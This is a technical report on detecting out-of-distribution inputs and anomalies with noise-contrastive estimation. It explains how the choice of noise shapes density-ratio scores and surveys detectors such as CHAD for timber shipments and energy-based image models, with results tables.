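The log-ratio and the classifier probability are available even if the noise density has no formula. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier to separate the in-distribution images from a large collection of other images. With equal numbers of both, the classifier's odds, h/(1 − h), estimate the density ratio. This classifier cannot provide the log-density, because there is no known formula for the density of the other images.

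### When two scores detect equally well

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) call two scores equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions. They prove that this holds exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other.

Applying an increasing function to a score keeps every pair of inputs in the same order, so the AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. Conversely, suppose two scores put inputs a and b in opposite orders. In a test where all in-distribution inputs lie very close to a and all OOD inputs very close to b, one score would have an AUROC near 1 and the other near 0.

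The first two scores in the table differ only by the constant c, so they rank inputs identically, and a badly estimated normalising constant does not affect the ranking. The constant matters if a detector compares the densities of separately trained models, such as one model per class, because each model has its own constant.

The classifier probability h is a strictly increasing function of the log-ratio G for every value of ν, so the two also rank inputs identically in exact arithmetic. In single precision with ν = 1, however, h rounds to exactly 1 once G exceeds about 17.3, and all inputs beyond that point tie, so G is safer to use.

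The log-density and the log-ratio generally rank inputs differently because the noise density varies between inputs. They give the same ranking if the noise is uniform over all possible inputs. They also agree in some other cases, such as the earlier example with data of σ = 1 and noise of σ = 4, both centred on zero, where both scores fall as distance from zero increases.

The theorem compares exact scores, but Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that a trained model may approach the ideal score extremely slowly, and that each method has its own biases. Two detectors that estimate equivalent scores can therefore perform differently.

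### An input far from both data and noise

Let the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and σ = 1, and the noise a Gaussian with mean 3 and σ = 1. The factors in front of the exponentials cancel, and the log-ratio is

G(x) = −x²/2 + (x − 3)²/2 = 4.5 − 3x.

The table gives the ideal scores for ν = 1.

| x | Log-density of data | Log-density of noise | Log-ratio | Classifier probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
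| −10 | −50.9 | −85.4 | 34.5 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0 | −0.9 | −5.4 | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| 2 | −2.9 | −1.4 | −1.5 | 0.182 |
| 3 | −5.4 | −0.9 | −4.5 | 0.011 |
| 10 | −50.9 | −25.4 | −25.5 | 8 × 10⁻¹² |

At x = −10 the classifier assigns a probability of almost 1 to the input being data, although the input lies ten standard deviations from the centre of the data. Both densities are tiny there, but the noise density is about 10¹⁵ times smaller than the data density. The classification is therefore correct if the input must come from one of the two distributions, but an OOD input comes from neither.

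Suppose two detectors each flag 5% of in-distribution inputs. The first uses the log-density and flags every x further than 1.96 from zero, while the second uses the log-ratio and flags every x above 1.645. If the OOD inputs follow the noise distribution, the first detector misses 15% of them and the second misses only 9%. If they lie around −10, the first flags all of them and the second flags none.

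The log-ratio is thus the better score when the noise represents the OOD inputs well. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the classifier probability is optimal when the OOD inputs encountered in deployment have the same distribution as the training noise. Their result does not guarantee this for other OOD inputs.

### Multiplying the noise density back in

Adding the noise's log-density to the log-ratio gives the log-density of the data. At x = −10, the log-ratio is 34.5 and the noise's log-density is −85.4, so the data's log-density is −50.9, and the detector flags the input.

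This correction is older than NCE. Hempstalk, Frank and Witten (2008), in *One-Class Classification by Combining Density and Class Probability Estimation*, wanted to recognise a computer user by typing rhythm, without training data from impostors. They fitted a Gaussian to one user's samples, drew artificial samples from it and trained decision trees to separate these from the real ones. They then used Bayes' rule to convert the trees' probability into a density, with the same formula as NCE. Unlike NCE, the method has no density model inside the classifier and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

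They tested it on ten typists, treating each in turn as the legitimate user and the other nine as impostors. The trees' probability alone had an average AUROC of 0.540, hardly better than chance. Multiplying the Gaussian density back in raised it to 0.897, but the Gaussian alone reached 0.891, so the classifier added very little.

Results on 15 public datasets were similar. The combined score beat the classifier alone on every dataset, but it beat the Gaussian alone on only six, tied with it on five and did worse on four. When the noise already resembles the data, the noise formula contains most of the information about the density, and a detector that uses only the classifier does not use that information.

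Friedland, Gentzel and Jensen (2014), in *Classifier-Adjusted Density Estimation for Anomaly Detection and One-Class Classification*, tested the correction more widely, with three noise distributions and five kinds of classifier. Multiplying by the noise density improved the average AUROC in all 15 combinations. They attribute the improvement to the low noise density far from the classifier's training samples, which lowers the score where the classifier's output is unreliable.

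### What a neural network does where it has no samples

The correct log-density at x = −10 depends on the model's form as well as the noise formula. Suppose the model is ln p_m(x) = −θ(x − μ)²/2 + c, which is the true form. Samples near the centre then determine θ, μ and c, which fix the density everywhere, including at −10.

If a neural network f(x) replaces this formula, fitting it in the centre no longer fixes its values in the tails. With 10,000 data points and 10,000 noise points, the chance that any lies below −6 is about one in 100,000. The training objective therefore does not constrain the network's output at −10, which might be −51 or 20. Adding the log noise density ln p_n(x) back to the log-ratio does not help, because the log-ratio in NCE is f(x) − ln p_n(x) and the sum is f(x).

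Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are made of linear pieces. If one keeps multiplying an input by larger numbers, the network eventually acts as a single linear function plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), uses this to show that ReLU classifiers almost always make high-confidence predictions far from their training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) relies on the same lemma. If f is a ReLU network, the estimated log-density in any given direction eventually keeps rising, keeps falling or stays flat, and where it rises, inputs look more normal the further away they are.

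Hempstalk's arrangement, in which the classifier is separate from the noise density, is safer at very large distances. A ReLU classifier's log-ratio grows at most in proportion to distance, while the log-density of Gaussian noise falls with the square of distance, so their sum, the estimated log-density, eventually falls. But the fall can start a long way from the data. In the example, suppose the classifier is correct as far as x = −4, where the log-ratio is 16.5, but beyond that the log-ratio rises by 12 per unit instead of 3. At x = −10 the log-ratio is 88.5 and the estimated log-density is 3.1, higher than at the centre of the data. By x = −20 the estimate has fallen to −56.9.

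Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and results about infinite distance apply to images only loosely. The more common problem for images is the large empty region between the data and the noise, where the network's output can take almost any value.

Several methods partly address this problem. Hein and colleagues train the classifier to have low confidence far from the data, using a technique similar to adversarial training. The 2023 paper adds an extra class and proves that its probability dominates those of the original classes far from the data. The density ratio is undefined where the noise density is zero, so Zhang and colleagues add a little Gaussian noise to both sets of training images to spread them out. Adding it to only one set would let the classifier tell the sets apart by the added noise, which would create a density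 chasm. These methods make a detector more cautious in empty regions, but they cannot determine the true density there.

### Setting the threshold

The builder can set the threshold without any OOD inputs:

1. Keep some in-distribution inputs out of training.
2. Compute their scores and sort them.
3. Choose an acceptable share of false alarms, such as 5%, and put the threshold at the score that 5% of these inputs fall below.

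The threshold must be set on held-out inputs because a flexible model often gives its training points higher densities than new points from the same distribution. A threshold set to flag 5% of the training points would then flag more than 5% of new ordinary inputs.

In the Gaussian example, the threshold is −2.84 for the log-density and −1.92 for the unnormalised log-density. The two thresholds differ by the log-constant, −0.92, and flag exactly the same inputs. Hempstalk and colleagues note that their estimate need not integrate to one for this reason. They also stress that the user can change the threshold at any time without retraining, unlike with the usual one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the data and requires the user to choose, before training, what share of the data to reject.

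The threshold is more precise when it is set with more held-out inputs. With 1,000 of them and a target of 5%, the actual false alarm rate is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of the target. With a target of 0.1%, a single held-out input would determine the threshold. When Hempstalk and colleagues aimed for a rate of 10%, they obtained rates from 7% to 18%. On the typing data, their method and the one-class SVM both rejected 11.3% of the legitimate user's samples, but the SVM accepted 33% of impostors' samples, while their method accepted 20%.

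The false alarm rate set on held-out data holds only while ordinary inputs keep the distribution of that data. Held-out data cannot set the detection rate, the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, because it depends on what those inputs turn out to be.

### Density levels as a classification problem

Five years before NCE, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel built the threshold into the classification problem in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005). Training a classifier against artificial anomalies was already a well-known heuristic, and they worked out when it is justified.

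They call an input anomalous if the density ratio of the data to a known reference distribution is at most some level ρ. The reference distribution plays the role of NCE's noise. If the data receive a total weight of 1/(1 + ρ) in the classification and the reference samples a total weight of ρ/(1 + ρ), the probability that an input with density ratio r is data is

r / (r + ρ).

This exceeds one half exactly when r exceeds ρ, so the boundary of the best classifier is also the boundary between normal and anomalous inputs. In NCE, ν takes the place of ρ, and a cut at h = 0.5 flags every input whose density ratio is below ν. Users choose ν to make the estimate accurate, so they have no reason to use this cut for detection. In the worked example with the wide Gaussian noise and ν = 10, it would flag every input.

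The framework also lets one compare detectors without real anomalies. Each detector has an alarm rate, the share of held-out data it flags, and a volume, the share of reference samples it accepts. Between two detectors with the same alarm rate, the one with the smaller volume is better. For the standard Gaussian and a uniform reference between −5 and 5, accepting everything within 1.96 of zero gives a volume of 39%. Le Lan and Dinh's rule, which accepts everything except the numbers closest to zero, has the same alarm rate but a volume of 99%. The comparison depends on the reference, and Steinwart and colleagues emphasise that the reference and ρ together define what counts as an anomaly.

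They applied the idea to an SVM and proved that, under mild conditions, it finds the correct boundary as the sample grows. One test used 16 months of network traffic from a single computer, with twelve measurements for each hour and uniform reference samples. By the weighted error rate, their SVM did about as well as a mixture of Gaussians, and both did much better than the one-class SVM and a single Gaussian at nearly all levels. The test measured how well each method found the boundary, not how many intrusions it would catch. The one-class SVM was also at a disadvantage because it does not use a reference distribution.

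The SVM must be retrained for each new level ρ because it learns only the boundary. NCE estimates the whole density ratio, so one trained model works for every threshold.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector flags 80% of these and 5% of the rest. It flags 80 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only 14% of its 575 alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.8%.

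Many applications have far fewer anomalies than this. Friedland and colleagues used six months of computer activity records from a business with about 5,500 employees, to which the data's creators had added artificial malicious behaviour. Each month has more than 100,000 records, one per user per day, and between 0.006% and 0.08% of them are malicious. Even at 0.08%, if a detector caught every malicious record with a 5% false alarm rate, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

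The detection rate was no more predictable in this test. A random forest trained against uniform noise had an AUROC of 0.978 on the October records and 0.483, slightly worse than chance, on the February records.

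## Detectors trained by noise-contrastive estimation and their results

Researchers have tested NCE-trained detectors on tabular data and small images. The detectors differ in how they generate noise. Some leave the noise density out of the final score, so they rank inputs by a density ratio, which can be high for an input that resembles neither the data nor the noise.

### Shipment records and network traffic

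In *Detecting Anomalies Through Contrast in Heterogeneous Data*, Datta, Muthiah and Ramakrishnan (2021) describe CHAD, a detector they built to find suspicious timber imports into the United States. A shipment record contains numbers, such as weight and value, and categories, such as carrier, port and product code, some with thousands of possible values. Past shipments are not labelled as legal or illegal. The usual noise distribution, a Gaussian matched to the data's mean and covariance, does not work here because these are undefined for categories such as carrier.

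CHAD instead makes its noise by corrupting real records, ten times for each record:

1. Pick at most half of the categorical fields, favouring those with many possible entries, and replace each entry with a random one from the same field.
2. Scale the numeric fields to run from 0 to 1 and pick about half of them. Add a random amount between 0.5 and 1.5 to some of these, and between −0.5 and 0.5 to the others.
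3. Convert the corrupted record into a latent code, a short list of numbers that summarises it, and add Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to each number.

The codes come from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an input and then reconstruct it. A corrupted record keeps most of its original entries, so it looks broadly like a real record but often contains an implausible combination of entries.

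A small classifier learns to separate the codes of real records from those of corrupted ones. The autoencoder first trains alone for 50 passes over the data, then both networks train together for 10, and finally the classifier trains alone for 25. For each real record x, the classifier's loss is

−γ ln f(x) − ln[1 − average of f over the ten corrupted records],

where f is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a record is real. The factor γ is a penalty for rejecting normal records. It starts at 1 and grows during the last stage. In ordinary NCE, such a factor would multiply the ideal odds, f/(1 − f), by γ for every record and leave the ranking unchanged. This agrees with the finding of Datta and colleagues that the results are not sensitive to γ.

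The second term differs slightly from NCE's, which averages ln(1 − f) over the noise samples instead of averaging f first. The two losses would be the same with one corrupted record per real record, but with ten, even an ideal classifier's odds do not give the density ratio exactly.

Datta and colleagues tested CHAD on five public datasets of network traffic, in which the anomalies are mostly attacks. They measured average precision, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is precision (the share of alarms that are real) averaged over all levels of recall (the share of anomalies the detector catches). A detector that scores records at random would get an average precision roughly equal to the share of anomalies in the test set. The table compares CHAD with the one-class SVM, with CHAD's own autoencoder scoring records by how badly it reconstructs them, and with Deep SVDD, which measures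 a code's distance from a central point.

| Dataset | CHAD | One-class SVM | Same autoencoder, reconstruction error | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCup99 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.961 | 0.682 |
| KDDCup99-N | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.584 | 0.978 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.789 | 0.384 | 0.651 | 0.745 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.755 | 0.849 | 0.889 | 0.610 |
| Gure-KDD | 0.757 | 0.687 | 0.680 | 0.631 |
| Average | 0.854 | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.729 |

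CHAD has the best average, even when three further baselines are included, but it comes first on only two datasets. Its lead over the one-class SVM is due entirely to UNSW-NB15. On the other four datasets, the SVM averages 0.881 and CHAD 0.870. However, the SVM's settings were tuned on labelled validation data, which a real user would not have.

The comparison with the same autoencoder is more informative about NCE, because the main difference is the classifier. CHAD outperforms the autoencoder on four of the five datasets. The gap is widest on KDDCup99-N, where one type of attack counts as normal and ordinary traffic counts as anomalous. Datta and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's poor result there to over-generalisation, meaning that it reconstructs the anomalies well too.

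### A ratio instead of a density

CHAD's output is a ratio, although Datta and colleagues call it a direct estimate of the likelihood. The corrupted codes have no density formula, so CHAD cannot multiply the ratio by the noise density to recover the likelihood. It uses its output, f, as the detection score, and a low score means a record looks more like a corrupted one than a real one.

The Gaussian noise added to the codes probably limits the damage. Datta and colleagues plotted the corrupted codes with and without this noise and found that it spreads them much more widely. The flatter the noise density, the more closely a ranking by ratio agrees with a ranking by density. Without the Gaussian noise, average precision fell from 0.972 to 0.933 on KDDCup99, from 0.768 to 0.698 on NSL-KDD and from 0.766 to 0.694 on Gure-KDD, and hardly changed on the other two datasets. The training loss was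 also lower without it, so the worse detector did better on the classification task.

The example that motivates CHAD departs further from density estimation. In two dimensions, Datta and colleagues draw uniform noise only where the data density is close to zero. A classifier trained against this noise reaches an average precision of 0.92. Because the noise avoids the data, the classifier learns which region the data occupy but not which parts of that region are dense.

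### Tests on timber shipments

Datta and colleagues had no labels for the timber records, so they trained CHAD on three sets of about 125,000 shipments and inspected the 100 lowest-scoring records in each test period. They counted a record as correctly flagged if it contained improbable entries, values or combinations, and 77, 86 and 91 of the 100 records met this criterion in the three periods. One of these was a shipment of meranti, a tropical hardwood, declared as coming from Chile. The training data contained no such product from Chile and none carried by that shipping company.

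This check shows that CHAD finds rare records, but not that they are suspicious. The result is also hard to judge without knowing how many randomly chosen records would pass the same check. Datta and colleagues note that CHAD does not distinguish a rare or new entry from an unlikely combination of common ones, which could be unfair to small or new traders.

A follow-up study by Datta, Muthiah and colleagues (2022), *Scrutinizing Shipment Records To Thwart Illegal Timber Trade*, tested detection on artificial anomalies. Each of its six datasets has two months of import records for training and the following month for testing. To make an anomaly, they replaced one categorical entry at random and moved one numeric value by 0.25 to 0.75 of its range. Anomalies made up 20% of each test set, so random scoring would get about 0.2.

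| Dataset | CHAD | One-class SVM | Same autoencoder, reconstruction error | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.931 | 0.562 | 0.630 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.170 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.944 | 0.598 | 0.682 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.756 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.320 | 0.939 | 0.908 |
| 6 | 0.986 | 0.933 | 0.577 | 0.712 |

CHAD is best on all six datasets and far more consistent than the others. The one-class SVM scores below chance on the second dataset. However, the test favours CHAD because its training noise, like the test anomalies, consists of records with replaced categories and shifted numbers. Datta and colleagues consider the two procedures distinct enough for a fair comparison, but a classifier's probability is the best possible score when the anomalies have the same distribution as the training noise, and this test comes close to that. A real smuggler filling in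 a form has every reason to choose a plausible combination of entries. The traffic datasets contain attacks that CHAD's noise was not designed to imitate, so they are a better guide to its performance on unknown anomalies.

### Conditional noise on photographs

Conditional NCE, in which each noise point is a perturbed copy of a data point, has done much worse on photographs. Elflein's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021) trained energy-based models on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian perturbations of different widths. Because the perturbation density is symmetric, it cancels out of the classifier. The model is therefore a density up to a constant, and its score needs no correction for the noise.

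The table gives average precision in per cent. The in-distribution images are the positive class, so a detector scores well if it gives CIFAR-10 images the highest densities. "Noise" means images of random pixels. "Unscaled SVHN" means images of house numbers with pixel values up to 255, far outside the range the model was trained on.

| Width of the perturbation | SVHN | LSUN | Noise | Unscaled SVHN |
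|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the data | 16.5 | 68.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1.0 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 19.5 | 82.4 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| 0.0001 | 23.0 | 64.2 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| 0.000001 | 31.5 | 54.8 | 93.8 | 24.6 |

The models detect random pixels and values outside the normal range, but they fail to detect SVHN images. With the standard test sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 and 26,032 SVHN images, a random score would get 27.8%, and a score that ranks every SVHN image above every CIFAR-10 image would get 15.4%. If Elflein used these sets, the widest perturbation gave nearly the worst possible result, because the model rated almost all house numbers as more normal than the animals and vehicles it was trained on.

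No perturbation width works well on every test. Narrowing the perturbation improves the SVHN result slightly, but only the narrowest setting gets above 27.8%. At that setting the detector can no longer recognise unscaled images, probably because training with such small perturbations compares only immediate neighbours. Elflein judged the results unsatisfactory, especially on SVHN, and left both NCE and conditional NCE out of the thesis's further experiments.

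NCE may not be at fault, because maximum likelihood, a very different way of fitting a density, produced the same error. In another experiment in the thesis, a flow fitted to CIFAR-10 by maximum likelihood scored 31.6% against SVHN. The lowest scores in that experiment are 30.7%, the minimum when the two test sets are equally large, so the flow also ranked nearly all of SVHN's house numbers above the training distribution.

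### Counting each noise sample a hundred times

Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*, obtained better results on images with a small change to the loss. Instead of drawing 100 noise samples for every data point, they keep the number of samples the same and multiply the weight of each noise sample by a factor M, such as 100. With r(x) = p_m(x)/p_n(x), the objective is

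average over the data of ln[r/(M + r)] + M · average over the noise of ln[M/(M + r)].

For unlimited samples this is the NCE objective with ν = M, and M = 1 gives the version with equal numbers of data and noise points. The new result concerns the gradient, which Yu and colleagues write as

∫ M/[M + r(x)] · [p_d(x) − p_m(x)] · ∇f(x) dx,

where f is the output of the network. Maximum likelihood has the same gradient without the factor M/(M + r). Where the model density is 99 times the noise density, this factor is 0.01 for M = 1 and about 0.5 for M = 100, so a larger M lets errors in dense regions influence training much more. As M grows, the factor approaches 1, so NCE approaches maximum likelihood at every step of training. Gutmann and Hyvärinen had shown this only for the final estimate.

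The extra weight adds almost no computation, but it multiplies the random error from having few noise samples. According to Yu and colleagues, the bias of the gradient falls in proportion to 1/M², while its variance can grow in proportion to M²/n for n samples. Performance therefore improves with M up to a point and then declines. They estimate that the best M is at most about one to ten times √n.

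A factor of 100 is also too small for a wide density chasm. With a gap of 20 nats, the factor in the gradient is still only about two in ten million at a typical data point. Yu and colleagues prove that normalised gradient steps need only a polynomial number of iterations for exponential families, but the proof assumes exact averages and a sufficiently large M. For practical use, they add either telescoping or a penalty on large log-ratios.

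One anomaly detector applies NCE to latent codes instead of pixels. It uses a model that generates an image by drawing a code z and decoding it. A latent energy-based model gives the codes a density proportional to exp(f(z)) · p_n(z), where p_n is the noise density. Unlike in CHAD, the noise density is part of the model.

The test uses MNIST with one digit left out of training and treated as the anomaly. Yu and colleagues took an existing model, DAMC, and replaced its density over codes with one trained by NCE. The table gives average precision for selected methods, with the anomalies as the positive class. The figures for their own method are averages over ten trials.

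| Method | Digit 1 | Digit 4 | Digit 5 | Digit 7 | Digit 9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.063 | 0.337 | 0.325 | 0.148 | 0.104 | 0.195 |
| Earlier latent energy-based model (ABP-LEBM) | 0.336 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.463 | 0.413 | 0.492 |
| MPDR-R | 0.844 | 0.711 | 0.757 | 0.850 | 0.569 | 0.746 |
| DAMC, original | 0.684 | 0.911 | 0.939 | 0.801 | 0.705 | 0.808 |
| DAMC with ordinary NCE | 0.702 | 0.829 | 0.764 | 0.605 | 0.502 | 0.680 |
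| DAMC with M = 100 | 0.910 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.779 | 0.699 | 0.847 |
| DAMC with M = 100, three telescoping stages | 0.959 | 0.935 | 0.959 | 0.845 | 0.854 | 0.910 |

Ordinary NCE made DAMC worse on four of the five digits. Raising M to 100 reversed the decline, but improved on the original model only for the digit 1. Combining M = 100 with telescoping clearly improved results on all five digits. The full method has the best result on every digit except 7, where two versions of MPDR, an energy-based method that does not use NCE, do slightly better.

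These are the strongest image results for an NCE-trained detector described in this report, but they come from greyscale digits, where the anomaly is always another digit. Yu and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 and larger colour images, but on those they tested the quality of generated images, not anomaly detection.

### Making an autoencoder fail on purpose

DAMC and similar models rely on latent codes, which makes NCE harder to apply. The density of an image is the sum of the contributions of every code that could have produced it, and this sum is usually too large to compute. A variational autoencoder (VAE) avoids the sum by maximising a lower bound on the log-density. Its encoder maps each image to a range of likely codes, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them.

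The same bound works for only half of the NCE objective. In the data term, replacing the density with a lower bound also lowers the objective, so maximising the result is safe. In the noise term, a lower density raises the objective, and the bound points the wrong way. Zach (2023), in *Fully Variational Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, solves this by replacing the logistic loss. The objective becomes

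average over the data of f₁(r) + average over the noise of f₀(r),

where r is again the model density divided by the noise density. If both functions are concave, meaning that their graphs never curve upwards, a lower bound is available for both terms. For the loss to favour the true density ratio, the slopes must also satisfy f₀′(r) = −r f₁′(r). The logistic loss meets the condition on the slopes, but its f₀ is convex.

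The simplest pair that meets all the requirements is f₁(r) = ln r and f₀(r) = −r. If the noise covers the model, the average of r over the noise is the integral of the model density. For a normalised model this integral is always 1, so the noise term is a constant and drops out, leaving the objective of a VAE. A VAE is therefore a special case of NCE in which the noise has no effect on training. The same pair also appears in the method of Yu and colleagues as the limit for very large M.

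The noise term matters again if the encoder assigns each image a single code and treats data and noise the same way. Training then rewards good reconstructions of the data and penalises good reconstructions of the noise. Zach tried this on MNIST with noise concentrated around images of the digit 1. The trained autoencoder reconstructed other digits well but turned ones into unrecognisable shapes, although the training data contained plenty of ones.

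In a second experiment, the noise samples were training images with random variation added to their pixels. The loss had a setting, α, and increasing it penalised well-reconstructed noise more heavily. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the reconstructions, in nats, for the smaller of two networks. Higher values mean better reconstructions.

| Method | Data | Noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
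| Ordinary autoencoder | 766 | −1,138 | 1,904 |
| VAE | 765 | −1,609 | 2,374 |
| α = 1/256 | 749 | −1,665 | 2,414 |
| α = 1/64 | 698 | −1,863 | 2,561 |
| α = 1/16 | 753 | −1,818 | 2,571 |

The difference between data and noise is 667 nats larger at α = 1/16 than with the ordinary autoencoder, but switching to a VAE accounts for 470 of those nats. In the larger network, the new loss adds at most 126 nats to the VAE's difference. An average difference doesn't determine how much the two groups overlap, so it cannot replace an AUROC.

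Zach suggests two uses for detection. Someone with contaminated training data and a separate collection of outliers could train the autoencoder to reject those outliers. A user could also force a detector to treat certain patterns as abnormal. Such a detector's reconstruction error would not be a density, even though the loss takes the noise density into account. The paper leaves testing OOD detection to future work.

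### Energy models trained by other means

Other recent energy-based detectors avoid NCE, and several generate noise samples from the model during training. *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses approximate maximum likelihood, which lowers the energy of real graph nodes and raises the energy of samples from the current model. It generates these samples with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a point a small step towards lower energy and adds a little random noise.

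Like CHAD, this detector works on latent codes. A graph encoder first summarises each node and its neighbours, so the sampler does not have to generate the graph's links. Chen and colleagues report an average AUROC 6.71% higher than earlier methods on graphs where linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, and 20.29% higher on graphs where they often do not. The detector needed no OOD examples during training. The encoder learns partly by distinguishing real nodes from nodes with shuffled features, a logistic task much like NCE, but the energy function is learned by maximum likelihood.

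*Deep-learning-based low-energy trigger algorithms for the Hyper-Kamiokande experiment* (2026) also trains a detector against altered copies of normal data, as CHAD does. The detector uses an energy function to pick out faint signals from the background recorded by the sensors of Hyper-Kamiokande, a neutrino experiment in Japan. Background events are the normal data. The method, a version of MPDR, encodes a background event, perturbs its code and decodes the result. A few Langevin steps then move this artificial event towards lower energy, while an extra term keeps it near the original. These steps focus training on artificial events that the current model wrongly treats as normal, whereas CHAD corrupts records in the same way throughout training.

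Such sampling takes a lot of computation. *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (Zemouri, 2026) trains an energy-based model and an autoencoder together on MNIST, and each training step includes twenty Langevin steps to make the artificial images. Denoising score matching, like NCE with fixed noise, avoids sampling from the model. It adds noise to the data and trains a network on a task similar to removing the noise. *STEP* (2026) uses this method to learn an energy for human poses in video, and combines the energies at several noise levels into one anomaly score.

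Avoiding NCE does not guarantee better detection. Elflein trained energy-based models by conditional NCE and by three other methods: contrastive divergence, a form of score matching, and VERA, which uses a second network to approximate the normalising constant. Compared with flows, average precision was 11.9% higher with contrastive divergence, 4.3% lower with score matching and 4.3% higher with VERA. On a table of measurements from electric motors, a flow scored 94.4%, while the models trained by these three methods scored between 45.7% and 72.8%.

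The space a model works in can matter as much as how it is trained. When Elflein fitted the score-matching model to a classifier's internal features instead of pixels, its result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 45.8% to 74.7%. Similarly, NCE detectors have worked on mixed tables of trade and traffic records and on handwritten digits, both after an encoder had compressed the inputs, but have failed on the pixels of colour photographs. The density chasm alone cannot explain this failure, because Elflein used perturbed copies that can lie as close to the data as the user likes.

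## How the choice of noise decides which inputs look abnormal

A detector that scores inputs by the density ratio, or by the classifier's output, measures how much more common an input is among the data than among the noise. Changing the noise changes how the detector ranks the same inputs, and so which ones look abnormal, even if the classifier is perfect.

Users of density-based detectors also choose a reference distribution, often without noticing. Gaussian mixtures, nearest-neighbour estimates and similar methods implicitly use the uniform distribution, as Steinwart and colleagues point out. They accept it as a default when nothing else is known about the anomalies, but consider other references more appropriate in some situations.

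### Density as a comparison with uniform noise

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier trained against uniform noise ranks inputs in the same order as their exact density does. The proof starts with any noise density q that is nonzero for every possible input. If p is the data density and ν is the noise ratio, the ideal classifier outputs p(x)/[p(x) + νq(x)]. This output rises with the density ratio p(x)/q(x), so the two rank inputs identically for any ν.

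If the noise is uniform and every pixel value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the noise density is 1 for every possible image. The density ratio then equals the data density, and the classifier's output is p(x)/[p(x) + ν]. With ν = 1, for example, densities of 0.5, 2 and 10 become probabilities of 0.33, 0.67 and 0.91. With ν = 10 they become 0.05, 0.17 and 0.50, so the inputs keep the same ranking.

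The first half of the proof also covers detectors that fit one density model to the data and another to a second distribution, and score each input by the ratio of the two densities. If both models are exact, this score is equivalent to an ideal classifier between the two distributions. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest using the classifier instead because it is easier to train.

They see the uniform case as further evidence against density as an OOD score for images, since a classifier should learn little about other photographs from telling animals and vehicles apart from random pixels. That is a fair worry about trained classifiers, but the proof is about an ideal classifier, whose output against uniform noise would determine the exact density of every photograph. The proof doesn't show whether that density is a good test of unfamiliarity.

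### Random pixels as noise

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier to separate CIFAR-10 images from random pixels. They compared it with two density models fitted to CIFAR-10, the autoregressive PixelCNN++ and a VAE. The table gives AUROCs. OpenImages is a large, varied collection of photographs.

| OOD images | Classifier against random pixels | PixelCNN++ density | VAE density |
|---|---|---|---|
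| Random pixels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Smoothed random pixels | 0.471 | 0.779 | 0.917 |
| SVHN | 0.712 | 0.071 | 0.210 |
| LSUN | 0.347 | 0.890 | 0.830 |
| CelebA | 0.351 | 0.578 | 0.481 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.473 | 0.530 | 0.513 |
| OpenImages | 0.447 | 0.705 | 0.556 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.412 | 0.440 | 0.551 |
| Mean without the first row | 0.459 | 0.570 | 0.580 |

All three detectors recognise random pixels perfectly, but none is reliable on any other inputs. If all three scores were close to the exact density, they would agree in every row. On SVHN the classifier and PixelCNN++ differ by 0.64, so at least one of them must estimate the density poorly.

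The classifier is the more likely cause. Its loss fell almost to zero in the first few passes over the data, leaving it little more to learn. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the differences between the detectors to random fluctuation, because uniform noise practically never produces anything like a photograph and so does not constrain how the model ranks them.

The density chasm between CIFAR-10 images and uniform noise is extremely wide. *A Forest from the Trees* (Li, Gao and Oliva, 2020) reports that an ordinary flow model needs 3.547 bits for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Uniformly random numbers with 256 possible values need 8 bits each. The KL divergence from CIFAR-10 to uniform noise is therefore at least about 9,500 nats, whereas classifiers start to misjudge density ratios when the divergence is around 20 nats.

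### Images as noise

Zhang and colleagues replace random pixels with other images. They write the in-distribution density as

p_in(x) = p_base(x) · s(x)/Z,

where the base distribution, p_base, covers a broad class of images, and s(x) is high for images whose content belongs to the in-distribution data. Solving for s(x) shows that it is proportional to the density ratio p_in(x)/p_base(x). A classifier between in-distribution and base images can estimate this ratio, a procedure called class ratio estimation. What all images have in common should affect both densities alike and cancel.

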